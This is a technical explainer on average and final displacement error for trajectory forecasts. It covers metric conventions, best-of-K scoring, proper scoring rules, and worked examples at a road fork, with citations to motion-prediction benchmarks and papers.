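# Average and final displacement error: choosing metrics for trajectory forecasts and judging their uncertainty

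## What displacement errors measure

Trajectory forecasting means predicting where a moving object will be over the next few seconds from where it has just been. Self-driving cars use forecasts of nearby vehicles and pedestrians to plan their own paths, and mobile robots use them to move among people. The usual way to score a forecast is to measure how far it was from the path the object actually took. The two most common measures are the average displacement error (ADE), which is the distance between predicted and actual position averaged over the whole forecast, and the final displacement error (FDE), which is that distance at the last moment only. Both make sense when the forecast is one path, but most current forecasters produce many possible paths, which makes it much less obvious how to measure the distance to the forecast.

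Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, describe motion prediction as a function that maps observations of the last few seconds to a prediction for the next few. The length of the predicted period is the prediction horizon. Anything that moves, such as a pedestrian or a truck, is called an agent. The input contains an agent's past positions and often also a map or the movements of nearby agents.

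For pedestrians the standard data are ETH and UCY, two small collections that researchers nearly always use together. They hold the paths of 2,206 people, which elevated cameras recorded in five outdoor scenes, in less than an hour of footage. Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, call the pair the de facto main benchmark of their field. Driving data come in far larger quantities. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, released 250,000 clips of 11 seconds from six American cities. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, released the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, over 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds that they cut into windows of about nine. The three benchmarks ask for rather different things:

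| Data | Observed past | Prediction horizon | Positions per second | Future steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH/UCY | 3.2 s | 4.8 s | 2.5 | 12 |
| Argoverse 2 | 5 s | 6 s | 10 | 60 |
| Waymo Open Motion | 1 s | 8 s | 10 | 80 |

*Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016) used the ETH/UCY split to test a neural network that models how neighbouring walkers affect one another. The split is still in use, and *A Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduced its own recordings from 30 to 2.5 positions per second to match it.

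### The two formulas

Write $y_t$ for the actual position at future step $t$, $\hat y_t$ for the predicted one, and $T$ for the number of future steps. Then

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat y_T-y_T\rVert,$$

where the double bars stand for straight-line (Euclidean, or L2) distance.

Take a pedestrian who has been walking along a pavement at 1.2 metres per second. The forecast extends the line. The pedestrian in fact slows a little and curves off to the left. With one step per second and made-up coordinates in metres:

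| Step | Predicted | Actual | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.2, 0.0) | (1.2, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| 2 | (2.4, 0.0) | (2.1, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (3.6, 0.0) | (3.0, 0.8) | 1.0 |
| 4 | (4.8, 0.0) | (3.6, 1.6) | 2.0 |

The ADE is (0.1 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 2.0) / 4 = 0.9 m and the FDE is 2.0 m.

The FDE is typically a bit more than twice the ADE. A post by the Stanford AI Lab puts the ratio at two to three for nearly every published method, a range that follows from how errors grow over time. If the error grows in proportion to time, as it does when the forecast has the speed slightly wrong, the ADE is $(T+1)/(2T)$ times the FDE, which is about half for long forecasts. If the error grows with the square of time, as when the forecast misses steady braking, the fraction tends to a third. A ratio far outside that range is suspicious. The post points to one set of results, for a model called Social Attention,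 with an ADE of 0.33 m and an FDE of 3.92 m after 12 steps. Twelve errors that average 0.33 m add up to 3.96 m, so if the last is 3.92 m, the other eleven would have to be practically zero.

Displacement error also ignores direction. A forecast that puts a car two metres too far along its own lane scores the same as one that puts it two metres into the next lane, although these are very different mistakes for a driver. Ettinger and colleagues accounted for this in their miss rate, which counts forecasts that fall too far from the truth, by setting separate thresholds for sideways and lengthwise error.

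### Where the measures came from

Finet and colleagues trace ADE to *You'll Never Walk Alone* (Pellegrini, Ess and colleagues, 2009), a paper on tracking several pedestrians at once. In their table of metrics, Finet and colleagues credit FDE to Alahi and colleagues, who reported the two errors together in 2016.

That 2016 paper also caused confusion by describing ADE as a "mean square error", a phrase that *Robust Trajectory Forecasting for Multiple Intelligent Agents in Dynamic Scene* (2020) repeats. The formulas in the Stanford post also include a square. With the square, the pedestrian above would get a mean square error of 1.3 square metres, or 1.15 m after taking the root, instead of 0.9 m. But the same post gives ADE and FDE in units of length, which a squared distance cannot have, so people almost certainly compute the plain distance. *Social GAN* (2018) defines ADE as an average L2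 distance, and Peng and colleagues do too. Some authors also report the root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight, separately under its own name.

Finet and colleagues reviewed work from 2020 to 2025 and found that displacement errors were still the dominant evaluation tool, which they considered a problem. Recent papers apply them to drivers changing lanes near a crash (*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026)), people crossing at junctions (*Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026)) and aircraft (*FlowATC* (2026)). The junction study also counts the cases whose error exceeds a tolerance, because an average can hide a few very bad forecasts.

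### Conventions that change the number

Two ADEs are comparable only if several choices behind them match, and papers do not always spell those choices out.

Most papers report displacement errors in metres, but *LoRFT* (2026), a benchmark built from fixed highway cameras, reports them in pixels because nobody had measured how the image maps onto the road. No single factor converts these errors into metres, since a pixel at the far end of the road covers more ground than one close to the camera. Displacement errors also depend on how many dimensions are included. *FlowATC*, for example, measures only horizontal distance and treats altitude separately.

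The sampling rate affects ADE but not FDE. Scoring the pedestrian above only at steps 2 and 4 raises the ADE from 0.9 to 1.25 m, though neither path has changed. The effect shrinks when there are many steps. An error that grows steadily to 8 m gives an ADE of 5 m over four steps and about 4.1 m over sixty.

The horizon usually matters most. Ettinger and colleagues scored one model on interacting vehicles at three horizons. Its error (the ADE of the best of several predicted paths) was 0.65 m at 3 seconds, 1.66 m at 5 and 4.16 m at 8, so it grew more than sixfold while the horizon grew less than threefold. An ADE without its horizon is therefore close to meaningless. In the aircraft data of *FlowATC*, the horizon varies because position reports arrive at irregular intervals. The last predicted step is 128 seconds ahead on average, and between 95 and 165 seconds ahead in the middle 80% of cases.

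ADE also depends on what is averaged over. Alahi and colleagues computed an ADE for each of the five ETH/UCY scenes and took the plain mean, so a crowded scene counts the same as a quiet one. Their model's 0.27 m is the average of scene errors that range from 0.11 to 0.50 m. The junction study averages over all test cases instead. The two methods can give very different results. If 100 people in one scene have an error of 0.5 m and 900 in another have 0.1 m, the average over scenes is 0.30 m and the average over people is 0.14 m. Mixing types of agent makes the problem worse. On the Waymo data, a baseline that assumes every agent keeps its current velocity has an ADE of 11.0 m for vehicles, 4.17 m for cyclists and 1.55 m for pedestrians. A pooled figure would mostly depend on how many of the agents are vehicles, so Ettinger and colleagues seem right to report the three types separately.

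Displacement errors also depend on which agents are scored. Both driving-dataset teams searched their recordings for turns, merges and other events that are hard to predict, so neither dataset is a random sample of traffic. Wilson and colleagues mark one "focal agent" per clip as the main target. The same constant-velocity baseline had an FDE of 7.89 m on the first Argoverse dataset, with a 3-second horizon, and 17.44 m on Argoverse 2, with a 6-second one. Some of that increase comes from the longer horizon and some from the choice of harder cases, but the two figures alone don't show how much comes from each.

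Small differences in displacement error also need care because the "actual" path is itself a measurement. Peng and colleagues, who recovered positions from ordinary surveillance video, report a mean reconstruction error of 0.28 m. Finet and colleagues note that leading pedestrian models often differ by only a few centimetres, and doubt that rankings based on such margins are reliable given sensor noise.

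The convention that causes the most trouble arises only when a forecaster offers several paths. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) writes a single displacement formula and then lists variants that use the last step only, the best path of several, or the average of the top few. Papers report all of these under nearly the same names. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* averages the error over 20 predicted paths. *Diffusion^2* (2025) gives the textbook formulas but reports the smallest error among 20. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) measures the distance to the average of the predicted paths. These are three different quantities, so their values are not directly comparable.

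### One past, several futures

A forecast may include several paths because the past does not determine the future. Two cars can approach a junction in the same lane at the same speed, and then one goes straight on while the other turns. Their last few seconds of motion may look the same, since the difference lies in where the drivers want to go. Finet and colleagues make the same point about pedestrians, and add that a model limited to one path may fail badly by predicting an "averaged" one.

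A forecaster that accounts for uncertainty produces a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to all possible future paths. For example, it might give 70% to going straight and 30% to turning. It can express this distribution in several forms.

A model can supply samples, which are paths drawn at random from its forecast distribution. If that distribution gives about a 70% chance of going straight on, about seven of ten samples would do so. Social GAN works this way. It is a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to turn random noise into lifelike data. According to the Stanford post, such networks yield only samples, so even the mean and variance of the forecast have to be estimated by repeated sampling.

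A forecaster can supply a density, a formula that gives the probability per unit of area at any point. Alahi and colleagues had their network output a two-dimensional bell curve for each next position. A single bell curve has only one peak, so the junction needs a mixture of two, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. It is easy to draw samples from a density, but getting a density from samples requires estimation.

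A forecaster can instead supply a short list of K paths, each with a confidence weight. Entrants to the Waymo challenge submit six paths with likelihoods for each agent, as *MotionLM* (2023) describes. For the junction, two paths weighted 0.7 and 0.3 would be enough. Unlike a set of samples, the list has explicit weights, so averaging its paths equally discards the forecaster's estimate of which are likelier.

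Averaging the samples' positions at each time step gives a mean path. ADE and FDE apply to it directly because it is a single path. If the samples split between two roads at a junction, the mean path runs between them.

The dataset records only the path a car took. If the car could have gone straight or turned, evaluators never see the true probabilities, such as a 70/30 split between the two. *The Trajectron* (2018), which introduced a probabilistic forecaster, notes that, as a result, ADE and FDE are useful for comparing models that return one path but neglect the variance of a distribution and the number of its peaks.

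### What an honest forecast is

Judging a distribution against a single outcome is an old problem that weather forecasters face daily. The standard tool is a scoring rule, a function $S(F,y)$ that takes a predictive distribution $F$ and the outcome $y$ and returns a number. We use the convention that lower scores are better, as with ADE and FDE.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome $Y$ follows the distribution $G$. It could report $G$, or it could report some other distribution $F$ in the hope of a better score. The rule is proper if that never pays on average:

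$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(G,Y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(F,Y)\qquad\text{for all } F \text{ and } G.$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $F=G$, so that every other report has a worse expected score. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, gives this definition and explains that such rules encourage honest predictions. "Honest" here means reporting the distribution one believes, so an honest forecaster can still be wrong. For a computer program, "belief" means the distribution it calculates before anyone adjusts the output to suit a score.

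A small change to a scoring rule can change which forecast it rewards. Suppose a forecaster believes with probability 0.7 that a car will go straight on rather than turn. The Brier score is the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 for straight on and 0 for a turn, so lower scores are better. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1. The honest report scores best, as it always does under the Brier score, which is strictly proper. If the score is the absolute gap instead, the expected score is 0.42 for reporting 0.7, 0.50 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming a certainty they don't have.

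The energy score is the best-known strictly proper scoring rule for whole paths. It compares the samples' distance from the outcome with their distance from one another.

Calibration and sharpness describe the quality of a predictive distribution. A distribution is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so regions meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time actually contain it that often. Sharpness is how concentrated the distribution is, regardless of the outcome.

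### The fork

In this example, a road splits at the junction into a main branch and a second branch. The forecast covers four time steps, at which the branches are 2, 4, 6 and 8 m apart. Of the cars that arrive with the same past trajectory, 70% take the main branch and 30% take the other. Each car follows its branch exactly, so the only uncertainty is which branch it takes. Real forecasts also involve uncertain speeds and some wandering within the lane, but here we know the correct forecast, which we never do in a benchmark.

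Four forecasters compete. Let all of them know the odds.

| Forecaster | What it returns | Distance from the main branch at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sampler | Samples, 70% on the main branch and 30% on the other | 0 m or 8 m |
| Mean path | Always the weighted average position | 2.4 m |
| Main branch only | Always the main branch | 0 m |
| Even sampler | Samples, 50% on each branch | 0 m or 8 m |

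Only the honest sampler's forecasts match its estimated probabilities. The main-branch forecaster's output implies more certainty than the odds support, and the even sampler's implies less. At the last step, the mean path is in a place where no car ever goes, 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 m from the main branch and 5.6 m from the other. A motion planner that relied on it would steer around empty ground.

The errors in this example all grow in the ratio 1:2:3:4. When a car takes the other branch, the main-branch forecaster is off by 2, 4, 6 and 8 m, so its ADE is 5 m and its FDE is 8 m. When a car takes the main branch, the mean path is off by 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 m, so its ADE is 1.5 m and its FDE is 2.4 m. Averaging over samples or choosing the nearest one doesn't change the ratio. Every ADE is therefore 5/8 of the matching FDE, so the two measures always rank the four forecasters in the same order, and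 FDE alone is enough to compare them.

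## Scoring the samples by their average error or by their mean

A forecaster that returns 20 sampled paths has 20 distances from the truth, and an evaluator who wants a single number has to decide how to combine them. Papers do this in three ways and call the result "ADE" each time. Let the samples' positions at some time step be $x_1,\dots,x_K$ and the actual position $y$:

| Convention | Procedure | Formula |
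|---|---|---|
| Averaged error | Measure every sample's distance, then average the distances | $\frac1K\sum_k\lVert x_k-y\rVert$ |
| Mean-path error | Average the positions, then measure one distance | $\lVert\frac1K\sum_k x_k-y\rVert$ |
| Top-path error | Pick the most probable path and measure its distance | $\lVert x_{k^*}-y\rVert$ |

Averaging over the time steps then gives an ADE, and the last step alone gives an FDE.

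Averaging the samples' errors can give a different score from averaging their positions first. If one sample is 1 m to the left of the truth and another is 1 m to the right, the averaged error is 1 m and the error of the mean path is zero. By the triangle inequality, the mean-path error is never larger than the averaged error, so a team can lower its ADE by averaging the positions first, without changing its model.

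### Which one a paper used

The formula in a paper rarely settles the question, because it usually contains one "predicted position" and doesn't explain where that position came from.

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* adds sampling to an existing highway model. It lists the resulting mean-path ADE in its main results table, next to the errors of models from other papers, and defines this metric in an appendix.

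Ullah and Baca (2026), in *AeroCast*, forecast the flight of drones that don't share their plans. At each time step their network outputs a weighted mixture of five bell curves. Their section on metrics defines ADE in the standard way. They explain only in the passage on training and in the caption of the network diagram that the predicted position comes from the curve with the largest weight, which makes the ADE a top-path error. This choice also affected how they trained the network. They worried that a mixture trained only to give the data a high probability might have no single curve close to the truth, so they added a small squared-error term that pulls the curve with the largest weight towards it.

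Other papers are more explicit. *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2020) reports the top-path error next to an average error weighted by each path's predicted probability. *Shifts* (2021), a benchmark for testing models on data unlike their training data, also separates the two, because a model in practical use eventually has to choose one path. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (2020) describes ADE as a metric for single-path predictions, but adds that people quite commonly apply it to distributions by averaging over them. *AIS-Based Vessel Trajectory Prediction Using Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2026) uses plain "ADE" for a fourth quantity, the smallest error among K paths.

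### What the averaged error rewards

Suppose a car's position along a road four seconds from now follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $s$. A point forecast at the centre misses by $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,s\approx0.80s$ on average. If a sampler draws its forecast from the same distribution, its error is the difference between two independent draws, the true position and the sample. That difference is Gaussian with variance $s^2+s^2$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt2\,s$ and the average miss rises to $\approx1.13s$.

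The same thing happens in two dimensions. If the standard deviation is $s$ in each direction, the expected FDE is $1.25s$ for the point forecast and $1.77s$ for the honest sample. The ratio is $\sqrt2$ in both cases, so honest sampling has about 41% more expected error than a point forecast that reports no uncertainty.

Shahroudi, Lepson and Kull (2024), in *Evaluation of Trajectory Distribution Predictions with Energy Score*, turn this into a proof that averaged ADE is improper. They take a one-dimensional future that is Gaussian at every step $t$, with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. One forecaster reports exactly that. A rival reports the same centres but lets its variance shrink towards zero. The rival's ADE approaches the left-hand side below, and the honest forecaster's is on the right:

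$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_t\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;<\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_t^2}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}.$$

Under a proper scoring rule, a false report never has a better expected score than the true one, so one counterexample is enough to show that a rule is not proper. The counterexample also covers FDE, because FDE is the ADE of a one-step forecast.

The argument holds for any true distribution, not just the bell curve. Each place $x$ has an expected distance from the outcome, and a sampler's averaged error is the average of these expected distances over its samples. An average can't be lower than its smallest value, so the forecaster does best by putting every sample where the expected distance is smallest, and a spread-out forecast can at most tie with that.

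The penalty depends on the distribution, but the triangle inequality limits it to a factor of two. A fork can come close to that limit. If 95% of cars took the main branch and the other branch ended 8 m away, always predicting the main branch would give an expected error of 0.40 m, while sampling the branches at their true frequencies would give 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 8 = 0.76 m.

Scoring samples by their average error seriously handicaps a forecaster that samples honestly when it is compared with a less skilled one that reports only the mean. Suppose an uninformed forecaster always reports the centre of a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, while an informed one can narrow the standard deviation to $s'$ and samples honestly from the narrower distribution. Their average errors are proportional to $s$ and $\sqrt2\,s'$, so the informed forecaster scores better only if $s'$ is below $0.71s$, which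 means it must explain more than half the variance.

*MoveBench* (Kay, Bar and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in real data. It collected 2.6 million satellite positions of animals from 110 species and tested forecasts of where an animal would be after an hour, 12 hours, a day or a week. The methods included four trained models, a random walk with realistic step lengths, and a baseline that always predicts that the animal stays where it is. The baseline always scored best by expected distance. This makes sense for animals that spend most of their lives around one place, because their next positions probably scatter fairly evenly around the current one, but the forecast is useless to anyone who wants to know where the animals go.

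The handicap can also distort comparisons within a single table. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* averages the error over 20 paths for models that sample, but uses the error of the single path for models that return only one. The paper defends averaging as more realistic than taking the smallest error, since nobody can know in advance which path will be best. That objection is fair, but averaging puts models whose samples reflect their real uncertainty at a disadvantage.

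In the paper's results at a 5-second horizon, a generative model has an averaged ADE of 0.860 m and a plain Transformer, which presumably returns one path, has 0.892 m. If both used equally good information and the generative model sampled from the correct distribution of future paths, its error should be around 40% higher than the Transformer's, but it is 4% lower. Either the generative model used much better information or its 20 paths were all close together. I would guess the second from how the error behaves, but the ADEs are compatible with both.

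Evaluators usually address the problem by taking the smallest of the K errors or by subtracting a term for the samples' spread from their average error.

### Median or mean

ADE rewards forecasting the mean only if the distance is squared. When the outcome is a single number, the best point forecast is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error (Gneiting, 2009, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*). In two dimensions, the counterpart of the median is the spatial (or geometric) median, which, as Kay and colleagues note, is the point forecast that minimises the expected ordinary Euclidean distance to the outcome.

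We can picture each possible outcome pulling on the forecast, with the best forecast where the pulls balance. With unsquared distance, an outcome pulls with a strength equal to its probability, at any distance. With squared distance, the pull also grows in proportion to the distance. If one place has more than half of the probability, the other outcomes together cannot outweigh it under unsquared distance, so the spatial median is exactly there. Under squared distance, unlikely but remote outcomes pull the forecast away from that place.

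At the fork, put the forecast $x$ metres from the main branch, on the line between the two branch ends. The expected distance is

$$0.7x+0.3(8-x)=2.4+0.4x,$$

which is smallest at $x=0$, on the main branch. The expected squared distance is $0.7x^2+0.3(8-x)^2$, which is smallest at $x=2.4$, where the mean path ends.

The mean and the spatial median agree when the future is symmetric and has one peak, as in the Gaussian example above. They differ when the distribution is skewed, even without a fork. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price that is usually small and occasionally very large, and scored 100,000 forecasts from each of several forecasters. The "statistician" knew the true process and always reported the correct mean, while the "pessimist" reported 0.05 every day. The statistician had a much lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute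 error, 0.96 against 0.97. A forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge but reported the median had an absolute error of 0.86. A car that will probably keep its speed but might brake hard also has a skewed future, so its mean position is some way behind its median position.

*Shifts* describes a T-junction where cars can go left or right, and argues that the optimal model would predict a path going straight on. That is true for squared distance if both turns are equally likely. Under unsquared distance, the point halfway between the two arms then scores the same as every other point on the line between them, including the arms themselves, and if one arm is more likely, the best forecast is on that arm.

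The spatial median isn't always a place where somebody might go, though. Suppose a car is equally likely to end up 10 m to the left of a junction's centre, 10 m to the right or 10 m straight ahead, so no place has more than half of the probability. The spatial median is 5.8 m straight ahead, where the car will not end up. Its expected distance from the car's final position is 9.1 m, compared with 9.4 m for the point 10 m straight ahead. The mean is closer to the centre, 3.3 m ahead.

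### The fork under each convention

These are the expected errors of the four forecasters at the last step, with distances in metres and squared distances in square metres:

| Forecaster | Averaged FDE | Mean-path FDE | Top-path FDE | Averaged squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sampler | 3.36 | 3.36 | **2.40** | 26.9 |
| Mean path | 3.36 | 3.36 | 3.36 | **13.4** |
| Main branch only | **2.40** | **2.40** | **2.40** | 19.2 |
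| Even sampler | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.40 or 5.60 | 32.0 |

The honest sampler has an averaged FDE of 3.36 m, because a sample and the car end up on different branches with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and each such sample misses by 8 m. The mean path also averages 3.36 m, since it misses by 2.4 m in 70% of cases and by 5.6 m in the other 30%. The main-branch forecaster misses by 8 m in 30% of cases, which averages 2.4 m. Half of the even sampler's samples are always 8 m off, so it averages 4 m.

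If a forecaster puts a share $q$ of its samples on the main branch, its averaged FDE is $5.6-3.2q$, which is lowest at $q=1$ rather than at the true value of 0.7. Shahroudi and colleagues report the same result for any outcome with two possibilities. If one has a probability above one half, a forecaster with a single sample does best by predicting it every time.

The first two columns agree only because the example has two exact branches and no other uncertainty. With some scatter around each branch, the honest sampler's mean-path error would be lower than its averaged error, as it is for the Gaussian. The even sampler has no most probable path, so its error in the top-path column depends on which branch the evaluator's code picks.

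Squaring the distance makes the mean path score best, at 13.4, although no car ever ends up at its endpoint. The honest sampler scores 26.9, which is exactly twice as much before rounding. The ratio is two for every distribution, because the expected squared distance between two independent draws is twice the expected squared distance from one draw to the mean.

A mean path can also be impossible in other ways. If half the samples turn left at a T-junction and half turn right, the sideways movements cancel out, so the mean path enters the junction and stops. In the highway model above, each sampled path obeys equations for how a car can accelerate and turn, but according to the appendix, the mean of those paths generally differs from the path the car would take with average acceleration and turning.

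### What a single path leaves out

The averaged error increases with the spread of the samples, but the mean-path and top-path errors don't measure spread. Two forecasters whose samples have the same mean path get the same mean-path error, even if one claims to know the position to within 10 cm and the other only to within 10 m.

The two variants of the highway model show that mean-path ADE doesn't measure how well a model judges its own uncertainty. One variant combines five separately trained networks, and the other makes repeated random changes to a single network. The five-network variant has the better mean-path ADE, 0.44 m against 0.54 m. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* also reports coverage, the share of cases in which the car ended up inside the region the model predicted. For regions meant to contain the car 95% of the time, coverage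 was 62.0% for the five-network variant and 67.5% for the other, so both were overconfident, the five-network variant more so. Averaged over many confidence levels, however, the five-network variant came closer to its stated probabilities.

The top-path error also doesn't measure how good a model's uncertainty estimates are. Ullah and Baca's model predicted a drone's position with about half the ADE of their best baseline (0.055 m, down from 0.111 m), but its uncertainty estimates were about as bad as those of the other models. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated and actual coverage and would ideally be zero, was between 0.64 and 0.68 for all five models they tested.

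Gneiting shows that a scoring rule is proper if it reduces a forecaster's distribution to one summary and scores that summary with an error whose expected value the summary minimises. Under a proper rule, forecasters can't expect to score better by reporting a distribution they don't believe. The squared error of the mean path is therefore proper, and so is the unsquared error of the spatial-median path. Neither is strictly proper, because a forecaster could report any other distribution with the same summary and score just as well.

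The usual mean-path ADE measures unsquared distance from the mean path, so it can reward misreporting. At the fork, the honest sampler could lower its mean-path FDE from 3.36 to 2.40 m by predicting that every car takes the main branch. The top-path error can also reward misreporting, though the fork doesn't show it. If a car ends up at 0 m with probability 40%, at 8 m with 30% and at 9 m with 30%, reporting the most probable position gives an expected error of 5.1 m, while falsely reporting 8 m as the most probable gives 3.5 m.

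### When one path is enough

None of this makes single-path errors wrong. Some users can only act on one path, and then the quality of that path is what matters. Gneiting argues that such a forecaster needs to know in advance either the error it will face or the summary it should report, because "your best prediction" could mean a mean, a median or something else. For trajectories this means choosing the summary according to what a miss costs:

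- If the cost grows in proportion to the distance, as when somebody has to walk from the predicted place to the actual one, the user should ask for the spatial median and score it with ordinary ADE or FDE.
- If the cost grows with the square of the distance, the mean path is the right report and squared error the right score. The usual mean-path ADE is also reasonable when the future is symmetric with one peak, as it may be for a car that is keeping its lane over a short horizon.
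- If a near miss is as bad as a far one, as for a camera with a narrow field of view that has to point at one spot, the most probable position is the best choice. The natural score is then how often the camera catches its target, and the top-path ADE is only a rough substitute.

*Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) proposes training a forecaster to produce a good distribution, then choosing what to report separately for each metric, so the model doesn't have to commit to any of these summaries. For distance-based metrics, the method draws many endpoints from the distribution and adjusts the reported endpoints step by step to minimize their expected error, as estimated from those draws. With one reported endpoint, this procedure finds the spatial median. At the fork, an honest sampler could use it to report the main branch and match the best FDE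 of 2.40 m, while still providing the 70/30 split to anyone who needs it.

The averaged error has the narrowest use. It is the expected error for a user who relies on one randomly chosen sample, but a user who has all 20 samples can do better by computing their median. If every forecaster in a comparison returns a single path, all three conventions give the same number.

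## Scoring only the best of K samples

The averaged error punishes a forecaster for every sampled path that the object did not take, including the perfectly plausible ones. The usual remedy is to score only the sample that came closest to the truth. If $x^k_t$ is the position of sample $k$ at step $t$, the best-of-K errors are

$$\text{minADE}_K=\min_{k\le K}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x^k_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \text{minFDE}_K=\min_{k\le K}\lVert x^k_T-y_T\rVert.$$

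Scoring only the best of K samples began as a training method. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, trace it to a 2016 paper on reconstructing three-dimensional objects from a single image. Social GAN and a few other pedestrian and vehicle models adopted it around 2018. During training, Social GAN drew several samples for each recorded walk and updated the network using only the error of the closest one. This "variety loss" encouraged the network to offer different paths instead of one average path. The same error was then used as a metric, on the argument that ADE is poorly suited to data with several possible futures. If a walker could pass a lamp post on either side, the recording shows only the side they chose, and a forecaster that offers both shouldn't be penalized for the other.

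That complaint about ADE is fair, since the honest sampler scored poorly on averaged FDE at the fork. But Thiede and Brahma object that papers adopted the variety loss as a metric and used it to compare models trained on that loss with older models trained on other losses.

### What the minimum runs over

"Best of K" is ambiguous, because the minimum can run over single time steps, whole paths, agents or whole scenes. Suppose a forecaster returns two samples for one pedestrian, with these made-up distances from the truth in metres:

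| Step | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| ADE | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The minADE is 0.9 m. If the code takes the minimum at each step and then averages, it gets (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.5 m. That is the error of a path the model never forecast, which starts on sample 1 and jumps to sample 2 halfway. The step-by-step result is never higher than the minADE, so this mistake can only make the model look better. A less serious ambiguity is that the lowest ADE and the lowest FDE can come from different samples, so some evaluators pick the path with the lowest final error and report its ADE.

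When a scene contains several people, the evaluator has to decide whether to pick the best sample for each person separately or one best sample for the whole scene. Suppose two people are walking straight at each other. Each can step to the north or the south side of the pavement, and the two sides are 1 m apart. In reality one steps north and the other south, so they pass. A forecaster returns two samples of the whole scene, one in which both step north and one in which both step south, so both samples end in a collision. If the evaluator picks the best sample for each person separately, each person's error is zero and the forecaster gets a perfect score. If the evaluator picks one sample for the whole scene, the error is 1 m for one person and zero for the other, an average of 0.5 m per person.

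The gap between scoring people separately and scoring them together widens quickly with the number of people. If ten people each have two equally likely options, 20 independent samples will almost certainly include the right option for any given person, but each sample has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right about all ten.

In *Joint Metrics Matter* (2023), Weng and colleagues argue for scene-level versions of ADE and FDE, which they call JADE and JFDE. They drew 20 samples from well-known pedestrian models on ETH/UCY and counted collisions between the predicted people. For Trajectron++, the collision rate was 0.113 in the sample closest to the truth, but 0.364 on average over all 20. PECNet, Y-Net and MemoNet had similar averages, from 0.33 to 0.37, while Social GAN, which is older than all four, had 0.153. So after several years of competition on per-agent best-of-20 errors, the typical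 sampled scene had more collisions. The problem is worse in crowded scenes. Trajectron++ had an average collision rate of 0.489 in the university scene, with about 26 pedestrians at a time, against 0.137 in the ETH scene, which averages 1.4 pedestrians. On a drone dataset with 1.5 people per scene, nearly every model had a rate of zero.

Scene-level scoring penalizes models that forecast people one at a time, even if they take each person's neighbours into account. Finet and colleagues distinguish this marginal prediction from joint prediction, which forecasts several people together. In a marginal model, the seventh sample for one person is unrelated to the seventh sample for another, so a scene-level minimum combines them arbitrarily. The penalty is reasonable if a robot has to plan around the whole group, but irrelevant to somebody who wants to know where one particular person will go.

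### The fork with K samples

Suppose that a car takes the main branch with probability $q$ and that a forecaster draws $K$ independent samples, each of which takes the main branch with probability $p$. The best-of-K error is zero if at least one sample is on the car's branch. It is 8 m only if all $K$ samples are on the other one. If the car takes the main branch, that happens with probability $(1-p)^K$, and if it takes the second branch, with probability $p^K$. The expected score is therefore

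$$\mathbb{E}[\text{minFDE}_K]=8\left[q(1-p)^K+(1-q)p^K\right].$$

For $K\ge2$, setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives $q(1-p)^{K-1}=(1-q)p^{K-1}$, or

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/(K-1)}.$$

The left side is the odds that the forecaster does best to report, and the right side is the true odds raised to a power that depends on $K$. With one sample the formula doesn't apply, because the score is just the average error, which rewards putting all the probability on one outcome. With two samples the exponent is 1, so the best report is the true odds. With more samples the best report moves towards an even split, whatever the true odds are. Shahroudi and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any outcome with two possibilities.

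For the fork, with $q=0.7$, the expected minFDE in metres is:

| K | Best share on the main branch | Score of that report | Honest sampler | Even sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.40 | 3.36 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 70% | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 54% | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.125 |
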